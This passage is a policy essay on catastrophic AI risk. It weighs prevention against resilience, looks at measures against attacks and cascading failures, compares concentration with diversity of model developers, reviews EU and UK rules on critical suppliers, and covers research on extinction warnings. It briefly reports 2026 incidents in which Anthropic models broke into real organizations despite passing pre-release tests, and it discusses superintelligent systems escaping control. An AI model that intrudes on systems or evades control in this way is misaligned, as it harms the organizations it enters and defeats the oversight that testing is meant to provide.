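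Reducing a risk factor can strengthen all three layers at once. If better cooperation between governments lowered $c$, $g$ and $e$ by 10% each, the chance of extinction would fall by 27%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give an example of the reverse from the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had caused planes to be rerouted there, and the crowded airport couldn't keep taxiing planes apart from those taking off.

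The model covers extinction but not other permanent losses, such as a world in which people live comfortably but have no influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not say how to divide money between risks, and they ignore interactions between layers. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic could slow the spread but also delay research on a treatment.

### Prevention or resilience?

In 2023, leading AI scientists and company executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It proposed no measures. People who want to stop a catastrophe at its source often favor licenses for powerful models, export controls on AI chips, or limits on releasing a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it. These policies make the most sense if $g$ and $e$ are both high, so that no one would get a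 second chance.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call such limits "nonproliferation" and mostly oppose them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that governments should focus on resilience. They doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events and no precise model to base an estimate on. So they prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

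Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups. The first protects democratic institutions, the free press and fair labor markets. The second builds capacity, for example by funding research and hiring technical experts into government. The third includes early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They expect these three groups to help however AI develops. The fourth, which includes releasing open models and having several competing regulators, would help if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

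Kapoor and Narayanan's follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also for the Knight Institute, replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that even AI's developers can't predict its dangerous abilities and that this justifies government restrictions on what companies can release. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that restrictions would delay access to these abilities by a few months at most. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no such physical bottleneck, and openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones.

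Kapoor and Narayanan point out that software security has survived a similar change. Automated tools that anyone can download have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders adopted the tools too, and had the advantage of better access to their own systems. They admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today.

A few months can matter a lot, though, if engineers use the time to repair flaws before attackers can exploit them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a version of this argument, since they think testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

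The disagreement about biological weapons is also narrower than it looks from the labels "resilience" and "prevention". It is mainly about whether to block an attack at the AI model or at the later steps an attacker has to take. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and governments to track dangerous materials. They call this resilience, but in the three-layer model it is prevention, because it lowers $c$.

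Laboratory suppliers can't prevent loss of control of an AI system, so the case for resilience is weaker for that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to give AI systems important work only after they have behaved reliably in less important work. The 2026 incidents weaken the case for relying on that, because Anthropic's models broke into real organizations after tests had failed to reveal misalignment that severe. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend cautiously pursuing the fourth group of measures, which makes sense only if an uncontrollable AI system is fairly unlikely, so they need a rough estimate of that probability despite their doubts about such estimates.

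They do offer a useful way to reduce the disagreement. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that researchers could find out whether it is. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. If research on AI could do the same, it might be worth more than any direct attempt to reduce the risk. It would probably be slower and less conclusive, because the risk from AI, unlike an asteroid's orbit, depends on what companies decide to build.

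Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis supports a third position: governing both pathways together. If disinformation and cyberattacks wear down a society's ability to survive a later shock, the regulators who deal with them are already working on existential risk. Separate agencies could each handle their own problem well and still miss how the problems interact. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more attention to harms such as inequality and the concentration of power, but think these are unlikely to become existential.

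Joint governance also has drawbacks, because a regulator who understands bank outages may know little about pathogens. It makes more sense for response than for prevention, because the same emergency staff, communications and power supplies are useful in many kinds of crisis, while preventing each danger takes different expertise.

### Measures that help with both

Several ordinary precautions work against a deliberate attack as well as against an accidental cascade.

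| Measure | Against an attacker or an escaped AI system | Against a spreading failure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmented networks | limits what an intruder can reach | keeps the failure in one part | little help if every part uses the same faulty model |
| Fast patching | closes flaws an attacker could use | removes weaknesses that many organizations share | a faulty update can cause an outage, as CrowdStrike's did |
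| Manual fallbacks | lets people switch off a compromised system | keeps essential services running | staff forget the procedures unless they practice |
| Incident reporting | warns others about new attacks or misbehavior | reveals which failures spread, and how far | victims may not know what happened, or may hide it |

Manual fallbacks also make gradual disempowerment easier to reverse, because a hospital that can treat patients for a week without its AI system can switch the system off or change supplier.

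Incident reporting would improve the comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so it contains the incidents that journalists found interesting. If a reporting rule also covered contained failures, researchers could count the small failures that did not spread. For most kinds of cascade, they lack that count, which they need to estimate how often small failures cascade.

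None of these four measures would do much against a pathogen once someone had released it. Responding to a release takes vaccines, protective equipment and disease surveillance, which also help in natural pandemics.

### Control or diversity?

The clearest conflict is over how many organizations should have the most capable models. If only a few have them, governments can monitor those few closely, which makes misuse easier to prevent. But more hospitals and banks then depend on the same models, and one flaw can affect them all. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

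To see both sides of the problem, suppose that each developer of a highly capable model has an independent 1% chance a year of having its model's weights stolen, and that all developers have equal market shares.

| Developers | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Customers affected if one developer's service fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 50% |
| 30 | 26% | 3% |

In the coupled networks that Buldyrev and colleagues modeled, with four links per node, losing 50% of the nodes in one network would cause a collapse, while losing 3% would not. If developers had equal shares of a market, one developer's failure would affect 50% of it with two developers and about 3% with 30. But moving from two developers to 30 also makes a theft 13 times as likely.

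Diversity probably helps less than the last column indicates, because models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. Those shared mistakes don't reduce the risk of theft that comes with diversity, since a thief needs to succeed only once. This favors tight control of any ability that could kill millions of people. For abilities used mainly to schedule operations or answer customers, theft matters much less and diversity is more valuable.

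This suggests restricting some abilities and not others. A hospital does not need a model that can help design a virus, so developers could reserve such abilities for vetted users while many companies supplied models for everyday work. The hospital could also protect itself with a backup supplier or a paper procedure, neither of which would help an attacker. Dangerous abilities would be hard to keep restricted, however, if openly available models gained them a few months later.

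Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise will work in general. They accept that open models could help a superintelligent system escape control, and that restrictions would concentrate the market. When a measure reduces one kind of risk but increases the other, the expected harm from each directly affects the choice, so people who rank the risks differently will keep choosing different policies.

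### Rules on shared suppliers

Financial regulators have done the most to address shared dependencies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to manage technology risks, report incidents, test their resilience and keep track of their outside suppliers.

DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate a supplier as critical. They consider its importance to the financial system, its role in essential activities and how easily customers could replace it. According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), the authorities designated 19 suppliers in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. A lead overseer can inspect a designated supplier,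 demand information and make recommendations, and the law allows fines in some circumstances.

At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for that list in future, but they set no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the scheme. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that designation could still leave regulators with limited control over cloud providers, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

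The European Central Bank has advised financial institutions to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and to arrange fallbacks across several suppliers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA*. The day after the Paris conference, Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reported calls for "quick and dirty" answers and for action on large technology companies that patch their products poorly.

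The UK has a similar scheme for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial companies at once. Its rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but bind a supplier only after the Treasury designates it. The Treasury made its first designations in July 2026, naming Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

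None of the nine is a specialist AI developer. Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked the government to designate major AI and cloud providers before the end of 2026, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. The government has therefore acted on the cloud part of that request. Oversight covers only the resilience of the services a supplier provides to financial companies, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. Google and Microsoft also sell AI models, but their designation does not necessarily cover those models.

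UK financial companies already rely heavily on outside AI. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found third-party AI in 53% of "high-materiality" systems, broadly those that matter most to a company (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). This figure doesn't show how many systems would stop if a single model failed, because they could use many suppliers and some may have backups. Regulators should be able to estimate that number better from 2027, when these companies have to report more detail about the suppliers they depend on.

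Under both schemes, banks remain responsible for the risks from their own suppliers. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, explain why that is not enough. A developer knows a model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and a bank using the model may never hear about those weaknesses. Other companies may have adapted the model in between, and some faults appear only when all the parts work together. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible but give others in the supply chain duties based on what each knows and controls.

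Direct oversight of AI developers would help fill that gap in knowledge and could make their services more reliable, but it would not give banks more suppliers to choose from. The two schemes also cover only finance, so they would not protect a hospital that relied on the same model.

### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Some critics say the focus on existential risk diverts attention from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornographic images. If they are right, warnings about a direct catastrophe would slow action on accumulating harms.

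*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines about existential risks, others read five about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter, though not every experiment included all three questions.

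Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. There was one sign of distraction from those harms in the second experiment, where people's ratings of how much they would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result just missed statistical significance after correction for testing many hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

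This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about competition for money and political time. The participants read a few headlines once and had no budget to divide. A foundation that pays for research on AI takeover cannot spend the same money on hospital backups, and a legislature can pass only a limited number of laws in a year.

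Warnings about extinction may also do little to win support for preventing it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They work for campaign and advocacy organizations, so they know the problem well but also have an interest in the answer. If they are right, campaigners who worry mainly about extinction might win more support by backing measures such as incident reporting, which also reduce everyday harms.
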